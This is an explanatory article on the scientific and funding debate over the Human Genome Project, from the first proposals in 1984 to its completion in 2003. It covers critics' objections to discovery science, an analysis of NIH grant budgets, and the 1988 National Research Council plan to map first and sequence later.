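# Discovery science and hypothesis-driven biology in the Human Genome Project debate

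## The two ways of doing biology and what the genome project set out to do

The Human Genome Project was an international research programme that mapped the human chromosomes and read the order of nearly all the chemical units in human DNA. It ran from 1990 to 2003 and involved laboratories in six countries. In the United States, it was funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, and the Department of Energy (DOE). The project cost about $3 billion.

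The genome project was an unusual way to do biology. Most molecular biologists in the 1980s worked in small laboratories, whose heads chose a mechanism they wanted to understand and designed experiments to investigate it. The planners of the genome project proposed to collect all the data first and leave other people to find out what the parts of the genome do. Biologists began arguing about the proposal almost as soon as they heard of it, and they kept arguing about the project and its successors long after it ended.

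### DNA, maps and sequences

DNA is a chain molecule made of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides or bases, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. An organism's genome is all of its DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, counting one set of chromosomes, the separate lengths into which cells pack their DNA. Most human cells hold two sets, one from each parent, making 46 chromosomes in 23 pairs. A single chromosome has between 50 million and 250 million bases. *Mapping Our Genes* (1988), a report by Congress's science advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment, gave legislators a sense of the scale by comparing bases to people, genes to towns and chromosomes to nations.

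A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for making a molecule, usually a protein. The cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA, a short-lived relative of DNA, and then builds the protein from that copy. Protein-coding sequence is the DNA whose bases spell out proteins. In *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand (2026) put the coding regions and the DNA immediately beside them at less than 5 percent of the genome. Both work at the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that grew out of the project. The rest of the genome is non-coding sequence. Some of it controls when genes are active, and a lot of it is repetitive. One of the critics' first questions was how much of it was worth reading.

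A laboratory can sequence genes and skip most of the rest of the genome by extracting messenger RNA from a tissue and using an enzyme to copy it back into DNA. The product, cDNA, represents only genes that the tissue has expressed, meaning switched on and copied into RNA. A short stretch read from a cDNA, usually a few hundred bases, is called an expressed sequence tag (EST) and is enough to identify the gene it came from.

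Mapping is different from sequencing. It means placing genes or pieces of DNA in order along the chromosomes, and there are two quite different ways to do it.

Geneticists make a linkage map by following markers (places where DNA differs recognisably between people) through several generations of families. When a parent makes an egg or a sperm cell, the two chromosomes of each pair swap segments. The closer together two markers lie on a chromosome, the less often this swapping separates them, so geneticists can work out the markers' order and rough spacing from how often they are inherited together. The unit of distance is the centimorgan; markers one centimorgan apart are separated in about one egg or sperm cell in a hundred. If a disease keeps turning up in the same relatives as one marker, the gene behind it probably lies near that marker, but geneticists still have to identify the gene.

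A physical map is made from the DNA itself, and its distances are in bases. Researchers cut the chromosomes into large fragments, grow copies of each fragment in bacteria or yeast, and use the overlaps between fragments to work out their order. Short sequences with known positions serve as landmarks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Human Genome Project*, a physical map published in 1995 had 15,086 landmarks, on average 199,000 bases apart.

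Sequencing fills in what lies between by reading the order of the bases. The project relied on the Sanger method, which the British biochemist Frederick Sanger had devised in the 1970s. A reaction makes many copies of a piece of DNA, and in each copy an altered base stops the copying at a random point. Researchers sort the copies by length and read the order from the base at the end of each one. The method works for only several hundred bases at a time, so laboratories broke each mapped fragment into small overlapping pieces, read those, and had computers join them where they overlapped. This fails for repetitive DNA because a piece from one repeat fits just as well against another, so the computer can't place it correctly. These failures are a large part of why the sequence had gaps.

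The end product was a reference genome, a standard sequence against which researchers compare others. It is not any one person's genome. NHGRI's fact sheet *Human Genome Project* attributes 70 percent of the original reference to one anonymous donor and the rest to 19 others.

Besides humans, the project took on five model organisms, which are species that biologists study because experiments on them are easy and their genes resemble ours. The five were the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, baker's yeast, a roundworm, a fruit fly and the mouse. According to DOE's *Human Genome Project Timeline*, the project included them to develop the technology and to help interpret what human genes do.

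### Hypothesis, question and size

In hypothesis-driven research, scientists make observations to test a proposed mechanism. Suppose a geneticist thinks that damage to a particular gene causes an inherited disease. She sequences that gene in patients and their healthy relatives. If she is right, nearly all the patients should have a damaging change in the gene, and almost none of the healthy relatives should. If the patients' copies look normal, her hypothesis is probably wrong.

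In discovery science, researchers collect a complete or very large body of data about a system before deciding which hypotheses to test with it. For the same disease, a geneticist might have no candidate gene, only a linkage study that places the cause somewhere in one stretch of a chromosome. The geneticist then reads every gene in that stretch, in patients and relatives, and looks for differences. NHGRI has paid for both kinds of work at once. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand describe a set of medical sequencing projects, the earliest from about 2005. Some sequenced genes already known to play a part in a disease, and others sequenced mapped regions where no one had yet identified a gene.

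The second example still assumes that the cause lies in the region, so the two approaches are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Hypothesis-driven work is also less tidy than the textbook version. Ratti and Stoeger (2026), in *Large-Scale Biology*, divide it into three phases. A laboratory starts with a loose guess, for instance that a certain protein matters to some process in the cell, because mutating the protein disrupts the process. It knows very little at that point about how the protein matters. In the long second phase, researchers derive predictions from the guess (often conflicting ones), interfere with the cells, drop the predictions that fail and sharpen the rest. Only in the third phase do they have a mechanism precise enough to confirm. The phases feed back into one another. On their account, data like the genome sequence can speed up the middle phase while the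 laboratory head remains free to choose the opening guess.

People who argue about discovery science often treat three properties as one: having no hypothesis, having no question, and being large. They come apart.

*System-driven Research*, a thesis from Dalhousie University in Canada, defines research as non-hypothesis-driven if no one designed its experiments around a specific testable hypothesis. Such research can still address a question. For example, researchers can try to find out how many genes humans have without predicting a number. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand doubt, however, that a hypothesis can exist in any meaningful sense without a question behind it.

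NHGRI's fact sheet describes the Human Genome Project as work that neither investigated a specific hypothesis nor directly answered questions posed beforehand. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand do list some questions: what the overall structure of a genome is at the level of sequence, how to identify genes within it, and how many genes there are. But they call these questions poorly formed, because biologists then knew so little about genomes, and they recall that for the most part such questions did not drive the project at the top of NIH. Individual investigators pursued them, and at a late stage joined the sequencing centres to draft the main themes of the 2001 paper. The two accounts differ less than they appear to, because the questions that did exist were too loose to determine what data to collect.

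A project's size is separate from whether it does discovery science or tests a hypothesis. Big biology means large, coordinated, centrally funded projects, as opposed to grants to single laboratories. A doctoral student who reads every gene in a short stretch of chromosome is doing discovery science without a consortium, while a drug trial with ten thousand patients is big, expensive and centrally run but tests a single hypothesis. Big biology also takes several forms, and Ratti and Stoeger include both central databases and consortia that spread the work among many small units. The genome project was less centrally directed than its reputation suggests. In their introduction to *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project and Genomics*, Donohue and Love (2026) use the NHGRI archive to show that the institute's staff and the laboratories they funded settled hard technical problems together,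 sometimes with considerable discord.

Large scale and the lack of a hypothesis are easy to confuse, since the genome project had both. Even the usual definition of discovery science mixes them. In *Beyond Serendipity*, Thomas credits the term to the biologist Leroy Hood and distinguishes discovery science from hypothesis-driven science by its reliance on large-scale observation.

The mixture had practical effects too. Schloss (2026), in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*, quotes Cheryl Corsaro, who ran the first NIH review panels for genome grants. She remembered a worry among her superiors that ordinary reviewers would see mapping proposals as large data-gathering exercises, "that is, non-hypothesis driven research", and would not appreciate them. NIH set up a separate panel, the Genome Study Section, which began reviewing applications in 1990.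 (Some biologists reject the category altogether; Wiley, in *Hypothesis-Free?*, maintains that even discovery-driven research needs a hypothesis to make any sense.)

### The project from first proposals to completion

The idea came out of meetings about technique. In December 1984 DOE co-sponsored a workshop at Alta, Utah, on detecting human mutations, which interested it because it had long studied the biological effects of radiation. The participants concluded that existing methods were far from adequate and discussed new ways of analysing DNA. In May 1985 Robert Sinsheimer, chancellor of the University of California at Santa Cruz, held the first meeting on sequencing the human genome. In March 1986 DOE held another in Santa Fe, New Mexico, to assess whether sequencing it was feasible, and the cancer researcher Renato Dulbecco argued publicly for doing so the same year. DOE then announced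 a Human Genome Initiative, with $5.3 million for pilot projects at its national laboratories. By June 1986, at a conference at Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island, scientists were arguing intensely over the plan.

Two official reports appeared in April 1988. The National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, recommended a concerted programme with mapping ahead of large-scale sequencing. Staff at the Office of Technology Assessment insisted that there was "no single human genome project, but instead many projects", and their list of the projects' aims ended with "and possibly" sequencing a large fraction of the human genome. According to their report, geneticists knew the chromosomal locations of just over 1,215 human genes and the functions of a few hundred, and had sequenced far less than 1 percent of the genome. The research council and a DOE advisory committee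 both recommended spending $200 million a year, or $3 billion over the 15 years that planners had in mind.

NIH and DOE agreed in October 1988 to coordinate their work, and a year later NIH had a genome centre under James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. The two agencies published their first five-year plan in April 1990. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Timeline* summarises its goals as mapping the human genome and determining its whole sequence, mapping and sequencing the genomes of other organisms, and developing technology for analysing DNA. None of these goals was to test a particular mechanism. The project officially began on 1 October 1990 and was expected to finish in 2005.

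Watson left in April 1992. According to NHGRI's chronology, he resigned; Donohue and Love write that the NIH director, Bernadine Healy, fired him over the patenting of expressed sequence tags and several other concerns. Francis Collins, a geneticist who had led searches for disease genes, took over in 1993. The maps were finished on time or early, a linkage map in 1994 and the physical map in 1995. The sequence looked less promising, since by the start of 1998 the project had spent about $1.8 billion and laboratories had sequenced 3 percent of the human genome.

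That May the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, later called Celera Genomics, that would sequence the whole genome in three years for a fraction of the cost. The public project moved its own completion date forward to 2003 and decided to publish a rough draft first. On 26 June 2000 Collins and Venter stood with President Clinton at the White House to announce that they had sequenced the human genome, although the public draft was still incomplete. NHGRI puts that draft at 90 percent of the genome, with more than 150,000 gaps, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia it had not yet reached 90 percent. Both teams published in February 2001, the public consortium in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*. By then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the public draft covered about 94 percent of the genome, though only about a quarter of it was in finished form.

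The consortium declared the project complete on 14 April 2003. By NHGRI's figures, which do not match the Stanford Encyclopedia's, the sequence covered 92 percent of the genome, up from 90 percent in the draft of June 2000. Quality improved more than coverage, with fewer than 400 gaps remaining and greater accuracy. "Complete" referred to the goal the participants had agreed on, which Donohue and Love explain was to resolve most of the euchromatin, the loosely packed DNA where most genes lie, and to leave aside the heterochromatin, which is densely packed and very hard to sequence. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium announced a sequence without gaps on 31 March 2022, using DNA from a cell line chosen because it made assembly easier.

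The Stanford Encyclopedia puts the project's cost at $2.7 billion from American agencies and £150 million from the Wellcome Trust, the British charity that paid for much of the sequencing at the Sanger Centre near Cambridge. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand warn that the American figure depends on which activities one counts. It can include pilot work on bacteria, yeast, worms and flies, and foreign contributions are difficult to estimate. The figure is also not the cost of sequencing one human genome. NHGRI began tracking that cost consistently only after the draft, and its first figure, for September 2001, was about $95 million.

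## The case against the project, 1986 to 1991

The people who first proposed sequencing the human genome wanted it for different reasons. Renato Dulbecco wanted it for cancer research. In *Large-Scale Biology*, Ratti and Stoeger quote his 1986 argument that biologists could use the sequence to make a probe for every gene, a piece of DNA that sticks to that gene or its RNA. They could then see which genes are active in individual cells and so find the ones involved in a cancer's progression. Sinsheimer (1991), in *The Human Genome Initiative*, hoped for much more, including answers to old arguments about human nature. Charles DeLisi proposed a five-year plan at the Department of Energy in 1986.

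Two Nobel laureates gave the project its most quotable support. Walter Gilbert of Harvard called the sequence "the Holy Grail of biology" in Time's *The Gene Hunt*. James Watson thought it "essentially immoral" not to get the job done as fast as possible, and Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who helped to run the project, later quoted this remark at the start of their account of it. The British geneticist Walter Bodmer made a more practical argument in his keynote talk at Cold Spring Harbor in June 1986. According to Cook-Deegan's history *The Gene Wars*, he told an audience of 311 that biologists would benefit from a reference dictionary of human DNA.

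### The opponents

Robert Weinberg, a cancer biologist at the Whitehead Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was among the first to object in print. In *The Case Against Gene Sequencing* (1987), he observed that opponents had been quieter than supporters, at least in public. Many people, he wrote, thought it "foolhardy and retrogressive" to argue against a project that promised "a mountain of new data". He expected engineers and biologists to solve the technical problems "in short order" and produce a "torrent of data", but he complained that the decision to go ahead already looked like "a fait accompli". In 1988 he answered Bodmer's case for sequencing with *The human genome sequence*, an article whose title included the question of what the sequence would do for us.

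In *There are two large questions*, Weinberg (1991) suggested that researchers start with cDNA, the copies of expressed genes, because sequencing was so expensive and cDNA would be far more useful and immediately applicable. He also worried about what employers and insurers would do with genetic information, and about the discovery of genetic differences between ethnic groups. His cDNA proposal was still discovery science, because a cDNA library is a large collection of sequences that researchers gather before they have a hypothesis about each gene in it. He was asking for a smaller and better-chosen collection, a different position from the one he took on cancer genomes in 2010.

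David Baltimore, another Nobel laureate, urged caution in his keynote address to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 1988, according to The Scientist's *NAS Report*. The project looked to him like a ploy to raise money, "justified by its public relations value, not its scientific value". In *A Project Justified by Its Public Relations Value*, he recommended that biologists continue as before, with each laboratory applying the new techniques as it saw fit. They should sequence genes and other important DNA first, then the most promising regions of chromosomes, and spread the effort over mice, flies and simpler organisms.

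Opposition became more organised in 1990. In February the biochemist Martin Rechsteiner of the University of Utah wrote to the acting director of NIH that the project was "mediocre science and terrible science policy". He also circulated a version of the letter among colleagues (Rechsteiner 1990), asking them to write to officials and senators; he thought 5,000 letters would have a significant impact. In July the Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis and his colleagues published a critique in *Science*, "The Human Genome and Other Initiatives" (Davis et al. 1990), arguing that the programme would reach its goals best if related programmes competed less for funds.

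Utz counts 55 letters to NIH from 33 institutions in *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, an online exhibit about the campaign. Elke Jordan, deputy director of the NIH genome centre, answered each one. The writers ranged from a medical school dean to Altmann (1990), a graduate student at Berkeley who had seen a copy of Rechsteiner's letter. NHGRI's *Letters Opposing the Human Genome Project* lists far more biochemistry departments than any other kind, and only two departments with genetics in their names. Rechsteiner believed an overwhelming majority of biologists thought the project a bad idea. Fifty-five letters can't establish that, although some who agreed with him may have been too busy to write, as one letter writer suspected.

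### The Department of Energy's motives

Several critics suspected that the project existed because the Department of Energy wanted work for its laboratories. Rechsteiner traced the idea to "the deserts of New Mexico", where the department's Los Alamos laboratory is, and noted that a senator from that state had introduced a bill to fund it. He thought that NIH had given the project "an air of medical legitimacy" by winning the contest to direct it. Don Gray, a company president in Ohio, wrote to NIH that a "shrinking and hard pressed department" had seen a chance for headlines and money. Davis argued more soberly in *Yes*, his side of a printed debate with the biologist Leroy Hood, that the programme was started by an administrator who was convinced that biomedical research was ready for centrally run big science, rather than by a committee of molecular geneticists with a pressing need.

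The department's radiation research did give it a scientific reason to be interested. The dates also fit poorly with Rechsteiner's version, since Sinsheimer held his meeting in Santa Cruz ten months before the department held its own in Santa Fe. Dulbecco, who worked at the Salk Institute in California, had reasons unrelated to national laboratories.

Still, the department did have an interest in the project, as the critics said. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it set up three genome centres in 1988 and 1989, all at its own laboratories. This interest helps to explain why the department moved earlier than NIH, but it has little bearing on whether the sequence would be useful. The critics had other arguments about that.

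### Data without a hypothesis

Sallie Boggs, who worked in radiation oncology at the University of Pittsburgh, made the complaint about hypotheses by comparing the project with ordinary grants. Boggs pointed out that many of those also included plans to clone a gene, but added, "The difference is that they know why". An assistant professor at Michigan State University wrote that researchers were already finding and sequencing the interesting parts of the genome, and that nobody needed the sequence of DNA with no established biological relevance. Robert Bloodgood, a cell biologist at the University of Virginia, doubted that the project was fundamentally scientific and compared it to putting a man on the moon.

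The three critics wanted a laboratory to have a reason for choosing a piece of DNA before it spent money sequencing it. They did not object to sequencing itself.

The advocates replied that a complete sequence would help answer questions nobody had asked yet. Bodmer made this point by comparing the sequence to a dictionary, whose compilers don't need to know which word a reader will look up. Dulbecco's argument about cancer was more specific. A researcher who already suspects a gene can clone it, but one without a candidate needs a way to look at all the genes. Supporters also asked how critics could tell which genes were important before anyone had found the rest.

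Joshua Lederberg, president of Rockefeller University, thought the two sides were closer than they sounded. In November 1986 he wrote that any version of the project that could win practical support was mostly a "repackaging" of what molecular biologists were already doing. It would include an inexpensive inventory of large overlapping DNA fragments, which would simplify individual searches for genes, and wider access to automated sequencing machines. He thought it a pity that something so obviously good needed "such fancy wrappings" to attract the public.

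Lederberg's reply works well for maps and machines, because a laboratory with a hypothesis can use both immediately. It works less well for sequencing all 3 billion bases, which most of the letter writers wanted to stop. Rechsteiner himself supported further work on the human genetic map.

### What a sequence would not tell

The critics' best scientific argument was that researchers could know a gene's sequence without knowing what the gene does, let alone how to treat a disease. Rechsteiner gave the example of RAS, a protein whose altered forms help cause cancers. Biologists had known its amino acid sequence and even its detailed three-dimensional structure for several years, but no treatment had followed. By contrast, Michael Brown and Joseph Goldstein had worked out how the body handles cholesterol without knowing where the relevant genes lay on the chromosomes. John Byers, a zoologist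 at the University of Idaho, wrote in his letter to a senator that researchers had known the sickle cell gene for more than 20 years without finding a cure.

A letter in The Scientist's *Gene Sequencing* concerned the more basic step of interpreting the sequence. Its writer accepted that a computer could scan DNA for stretches that looked like genes or like switches controlling them, but said that without supporting experiments such identifications were "purely hypothetical". The writer also noted that biologists had not yet sequenced the bacterium *E. coli*, whose genome has only about 4 million bases.

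The advocates had no good way to deny that biologists would have to study other organisms to understand human genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the project's official planners agreed: the Office of Technology Assessment accepted the point, and the National Research Council recommended sequencing some of those organisms too.

The critics also cited cystic fibrosis and muscular dystrophy, because researchers had found the genes behind both diseases without a genome sequence. Rechsteiner thought it far better to go after particular diseases this way than to "sequence yards of DNA" in the hope of hitting something medically important. Many of the letters added that most of this DNA coded for nothing. But Rechsteiner acknowledged that the searches had needed a reasonable linkage map, and the same map can help in the search for many different genes. So the critics accepted some collecting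 of data in advance, and the disagreement was about how much was worth paying for.

Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate at Johns Hopkins, recommended in his letter that NIH follow the approach of his colleague Victor McKusick and sequence only the portions of the genome related to disease. McKusick, however, supported the genome project and evidently saw no need to choose between the two.

### Dull work and the training of scientists

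Many of the letter writers were university teachers, and they were angriest about what the project would do to students. After seeing a headline in January 1990 about researchers discouraged by the drudgery of mapping, Rechsteiner asked what word applied to sequencing if mapping was drudgery. He expected graduate students to stay away and "armies of technicians" to do the work. Mary Sue Coleman, a biochemist at the University of Kentucky, had read that students were already refusing such projects. K. M. Beckingham, a molecular biologist at Rice University, wrote to NIH that a young scientist drawn into the project would come out of it as "the worst kind of mindless technician".

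A technician at the Scripps Clinic in California also objected, writing to NIH that technicians thrived on knowledge too and that the project would require only a single skill of them. Even people who favoured genome research found sequencing tedious. The molecular biologist Sydney Brenner, who had started genome work in Britain, joked that the job should go to prisoners, with the biggest chromosomes for those who had committed the worst crimes (Vermeulen, *Big Biology*, 2016).

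In *No*, his answer to Davis, Hood agreed that the routine tasks were repetitive manual labour, but pointed out that this was true of molecular biology in general. The project was developing machines to do much of that labour, and was bringing chemists and computer scientists into biology to build them. This is a good answer to the charge of dullness if the machines work, but only a partial answer on training, because a student who helps to invent a sequencing machine gets a very different education from one who loads it.

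Utz writes that the project later attracted mathematicians, statisticians, computer engineers and legal experts as well as biologists, and that many of the people it funded went on to do important work in other fields. That counts against the prediction that only the least able would join, though we can't infer from it what daily work most people in the sequencing centres did.

Critics such as Byers warned that the work would be concentrated in a few large laboratories, and they were right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, five centres did 85 percent of the sequencing. Utz credits most of it to individual laboratories with ordinary types of NIH grant, which is hard to reconcile with that figure unless the big centres count as individual laboratories.

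### Whether the project took money from single laboratories

According to Utz, all 55 letter writers objected to the cost. Most of them depended on the R01, NIH's standard grant for investigator-proposed projects, and they thought the genome project would be funded with R01 money. Rechsteiner calculated that $200 million a year would fund either 1,000 R01 grants or about ten block grants to sequencing centres. Watson had told *Science* that "Two hundred million dollars is not all that much money", and Rechsteiner replied that it might look like all the money in the world to a struggling assistant professor facing tenure.

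Samuel Cukierman of the University of California at Riverside was one such assistant professor. His letter explained that NIH reviewers had given his application a score reserved for outstanding or excellent work, but that NIH had turned it down for lack of money. He had asked for less than $100,000 a year. David Brown, dean of the medical school at the University of Minnesota, argued that NIH could not afford a massive increase for the project and still support biomedical research broadly, though he didn't dispute that the project might produce something significant. Byers would have dropped his opposition if Congress had paid for the project with new money.

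Jordan, replying for the genome centre, said that the critics had misunderstood the budget. In a message to an online discussion group in May 1990, she explained that presidents propose NIH's budget and Congress sets it, and that the genome programme was "much too small" to be responsible for the squeeze. Jordan (1990), in *Further Response Re: Davison Commentary*, supported this with ten years of figures. In her table, a research project grant is any grant for work that investigators proposed themselves, including the R01. The awards column counts new grants and renewals, for which applicants had to compete that year.

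| Year | NIH budget ($ million) | Research project grants running | Competing awards | Average length (years) | Average yearly cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 5,122 | 18,357 | 6,246 | 3.4 | 147 |
| 1986 | 5,300 | 18,796 | 6,211 | 3.6 | 150 |
| 1987 | 6,175 | 19,583 | 6,453 | 3.9 | 175 |
| 1988 | 6,610 | 20,202 | 6,213 | 4.1 | 177 |
| 1989 | 7,158 | 20,681 | 5,382 | 4.2 | 183 |
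| 1990 (estimate) | 7,576 | 20,316 | 4,633 | 4.3 | 204 |
| 1991 (request) | 7,930 | 20,439 | 5,095 | 4.3 | 208 |

The genome centre's budget for 1990 was nearly $60 million, according to the project's newsletter, Human Genome News (1990). That was 0.8 percent of the NIH budget. Anderson, in *Genome Project Planners Vie For Leadership*, reports about $53 million for the whole American effort in 1989. Even if NIH had paid for all of it, with nothing from the Department of Energy, it would have been 0.7 percent of the NIH budget.

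The number of competing NIH awards did fall between 1988 and 1990, by 1,580, or about a quarter. But the genome centre's $60 million would have paid for only about 290 new grants at the average cost in 1990, less than a fifth of the fall. Even this overstates the number of grants lost, since the centre was already spending part of its money on more than 140 grants for individual research projects.

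Longer grants probably explain much more of the fall. If 20,000 grants are running and each lasts 3.3 years, the average at the start of the decade, about 6,100 come up for competition each year. If each lasts 4.3 years, only about 4,700 do. This estimate is rough because grants lengthened gradually, but it is very close to the 4,633 awards that NIH expected to make in 1990. The change helped scientists who already held grants. The people most likely to write angry letters were those it hurt, namely newcomers and anyone whose grant happened to run out that year.

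One figure in Jordan's table does favour the critics. The share of the NIH budget going to research project grants fell from 56.4 percent in 1989 to 55.4 percent in 1990. One percent of the 1990 budget was $76 million, more than the genome centre's entire budget. But the table doesn't show whether any of that money went to the genome centre.

Jordan's numbers also can't be used to calculate a success rate, which is awards divided by applications, because they cover only awards. Among the letter writers, the assistant professor at Michigan State expected NIH to fund 13 to 14 percent of the applications before one review panel, and Charles Buck, a young researcher at Utah, put the national figure at 10 percent of approved grants. These figures show how desperate applicants felt, but the first covers only one panel, and neither writer compared the rate with those from before the genome project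 began.

The objection is stronger if one looks ahead from 1990, as Rechsteiner did. The planners wanted $200 million a year. At the average cost for 1990, that would pay for 980 grants, close to his figure of 1,000 and nearly 5 percent of all the research project grants then running. With grants lasting 4.3 years, it would fund about 230 new grants a year, not 1,000 as the Scripps technician thought. Losing 980 grants would have hurt, although some of the $200 million was to come from the Department of Energy, which didn't fund R01 grants.

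All of these calculations assume that, without the genome project, Congress would have given NIH the same money for ordinary grants. Nobody can check that, and Congress might have spent the money elsewhere, since genome research had had its own budgets at both agencies since fiscal year 1988. Steven Wiley thought the project a waste of money at the time, and his university colleagues wrote protest letters. In *Big Biology is Here to Stay*, he later concluded that "We were all wrong", because the project's success had helped to justify doubling the NIH budget. If he is right, small laboratories eventually gained from the project. But the doubling didn't begin until 1998, too late to help any assistant professor who had lost a laboratory in 1990.

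## The 1988 plan to map first and sequence later

The $200-million-a-year project that Rechsteiner criticized in 1990 came from two committees of scientists. The National Research Council appointed the more influential one, partly because of objections like his, to decide whether the project was desirable and feasible. Its report, *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), endorsed the project but recommended postponing most of the sequencing.

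The chairman was Bruce Alberts, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco, who had defended small laboratories in a 1985 editorial in the journal *Cell*. Another member, David Botstein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had spoken against a crash sequencing programme at Cold Spring Harbor in 1986. James Watson, Victor McKusick and Leroy Hood, who were also members, all favoured the genome project. Walter Gilbert joined the committee but later left.

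Alberts wrote in the preface that the members' opinions "coalesced" as they learned more. That is some evidence for the plan, since several of them were doubtful at first. But the council chose people whose fields dealt directly or indirectly with DNA, and the letters of 1990 show that many other biologists remained unconvinced.

### Why a shared set of clones would pay for itself

The committee wanted full-scale mapping to begin immediately. Its main economic argument concerned clones, the copied DNA fragments that researchers put in order to make a physical map.

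Suppose two laboratories are looking for different disease genes on the same chromosome. Each tests a large, unsorted collection of clones to find the few that come from the right region, and ignores the rest. The second laboratory searches much the same material as the first, but learns nothing from the clones the first one ignored. The committee compared this to finding a needle in a haystack over and over again.

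If one project maps every clone, none is wasted. A laboratory that has traced its gene to a region can order the clones for that region from a central stock. In a 1991 history of federal genome policy, Cook-Deegan gave the example of Huntington's disease. Geneticists had traced the gene to the tip of chromosome 4 in 1983, but after seven years of intensive work they still hadn't identified it. With an ordered set of clones already available, they could have started studying the DNA as soon as they knew the location.

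The collection pays for itself if the total saving from all the searches exceeds the cost of making it. The committee thought this would happen quickly but offered no calculation. It had good reason to expect many searches, because doctors knew of more than 3,000 inherited disorders and researchers had identified the gene in fewer than 3 percent of them.

The argument is weaker for the last clones in the collection. The committee warned that isolating the final 10 to 15 percent might cost as much as isolating all the others, which would make each of these last clones roughly six to nine times as expensive.

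The Office of Technology Assessment called the same difficulty a commons problem, because everyone benefits from maps and databases but no single laboratory has much reason to pay for them. Its staff did not extend the argument to sequencing the whole genome. They thought only a smaller trial could show whether sequencing it all would also save effort.

The committee also asked for a linkage map with markers one centimorgan apart, at a cost of about $40 million. One centimorgan corresponds on average to about a million bases, so the map would need around 3,000 markers. A geneticist studying an affected family would first test about 150 of them, spaced 20 centimorgans apart. Any disease gene would then lie within about 10 centimorgans of a marker, close enough to detect in a reasonably large family, and the geneticist could narrow the region with more markers nearby.

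Mapping also had support outside the universities. According to Scrip's *Human Genome Mapping Should Take Precedence over Gene Sequencing*, the president of the Industrial Biotechnology Association told a Senate subcommittee that there was more agreement on the value of a map with a partial sequence than on the value of a map with a complete sequence.

### Why the sequence had to wait

The committee considered three ways to handle sequencing: starting at once in one or a few large centres, paying for better technology and pilot projects first, or making no special effort. It rejected an immediate start because of the cost, and the last option because the sequence might then take more than 20 years or never be finished.

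In 1987 a skilled worker in a well-equipped laboratory produced between 50,000 and 100,000 bases of finished sequence a year. Counting salary, supplies and overheads, that worker cost about $100,000, so each base cost between $1 and $2. At the faster rate, which nobody had yet sustained, the human genome would take

3,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 30,000 person-years,

and cost $3 billion. At the slower rate, both figures double. The committee also thought biologists would need sequences from other species to interpret the human one, and expected these to double the amount of sequencing again.

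The committee wanted American laboratories to be able to sequence 1 billion bases a year by 2000. With the methods of 1987, this would have taken 10,000 workers, but the committee planned for only 1,200 to 1,500 people in the whole project, many of whom would be making maps or building machines. A fivefold improvement would cut the number of sequencing workers to 2,000, still more than the whole project would employ, and a second fivefold improvement would cut it to 400.

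This is why the committee cared so much about fivefold to tenfold improvements. It divided the project into three five-year periods and assumed that each would handle work five times as complex as the one before for the same money. Two such steps would reduce the cost of sequencing a base from $1 to 4 cents, and the cost of sequencing the human genome from $3 billion to $120 million.

(The whole project's budget happened to be $3 billion as well, but it also covered maps, technology, databases and other species.)

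Meanwhile, laboratories would attempt pilot sequences of about 1 million continuous bases. The longest stretch of human DNA yet sequenced, around the growth hormone gene, was 150,000 bases. A pilot would need 10 to 20 person-years at existing speeds. It would show whether repetitive DNA disrupted the assembly, whether some DNA failed to grow as clones, and whether researchers could recognise new genes correctly.

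The common summary of the plan, "map first, sequence later", accurately describes where most of the money was to go, but the committee wanted a less strict order than it suggests. The members specifically opposed "a centrally imposed plan to proceed from lower to higher resolution", such as proposals to finish the whole physical map before starting any pilot sequencing. They expected researchers to press ahead with regions that interested them. Different kinds of mapping were to run in parallel, and in principle larger-scale sequencing could start on any stretch of chromosome as soon as its clones were in order.

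So the plan left a fair amount of room for hypothesis-driven research. A laboratory with a theory about one region could sequence it early, and the committee wanted ordinary grants to go on paying for work on single genes. (It also answered the argument for sequencing only cDNA, mainly by predicting that sorting out the genes beforehand would eventually cost more effort than it saved.)

### Money, laboratories and leadership

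The committee insisted on new money, because taking funds from biologists' grants would defeat the purpose of a project meant to help them. Spending would reach $200 million in the third year, about 3 percent of what the government spent on biological research. Roughly $120 million would pay for 1,200 people, $55 million for buildings and equipment, and $25 million for the clone stock, the databases, quality control and a scientific advisory board.

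The Office of Technology Assessment was less confident that the money could be kept separate. Its staff pointed out that the agencies funding genome projects would be the same ones that supported neuroscience, immunology and cancer research. Any new money the committee recommended would have to come from Congress.

The committee advised against building one or a few large production centres "at present". It preferred about ten medium-sized centres of perhaps 30 to 100 people each, alongside many small laboratories. Nearly all the important methods in molecular biology had come from small groups, and if several centres competed for grants, the agencies could see which ones deserved more funding. But the members described sequencing as "an exercise of production, not of research". If that's right, large centres make sense once the methods work, and the committee didn't rule them out for later.

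The Department of Energy's advisers had reached similar conclusions about the science a year earlier, in the Health and Environmental Research Advisory Committee's *Report on the Human Genome Initiative* (1987). The two reports weren't fully independent, because Hood and the mapping specialist Charles Cantor worked on both. Renato Dulbecco and Robert Sinsheimer, two of the project's first proponents, were also among the department's advisers. The reports differed mainly on who should be in charge of the project.

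| | Health and Environmental Research Advisory Committee | National Research Council | Office of Technology Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 1987 | April 1988 | April 1988 |
| Order of work | Physical map in 5 to 7 years; sequence as the long-term goal | Maps and pilot sequences at once; large-scale sequencing when technology allows | Maps, databases and technology; pilots to show whether large-scale sequencing is sensible |
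| Yearly cost | $40 million, rising to $200 million over five years | $200 million from the third year | $47 million, rising to $228 million in the fifth year |
| Leadership | Department of Energy | One federal agency, not named | Preferably a task force of several agencies |

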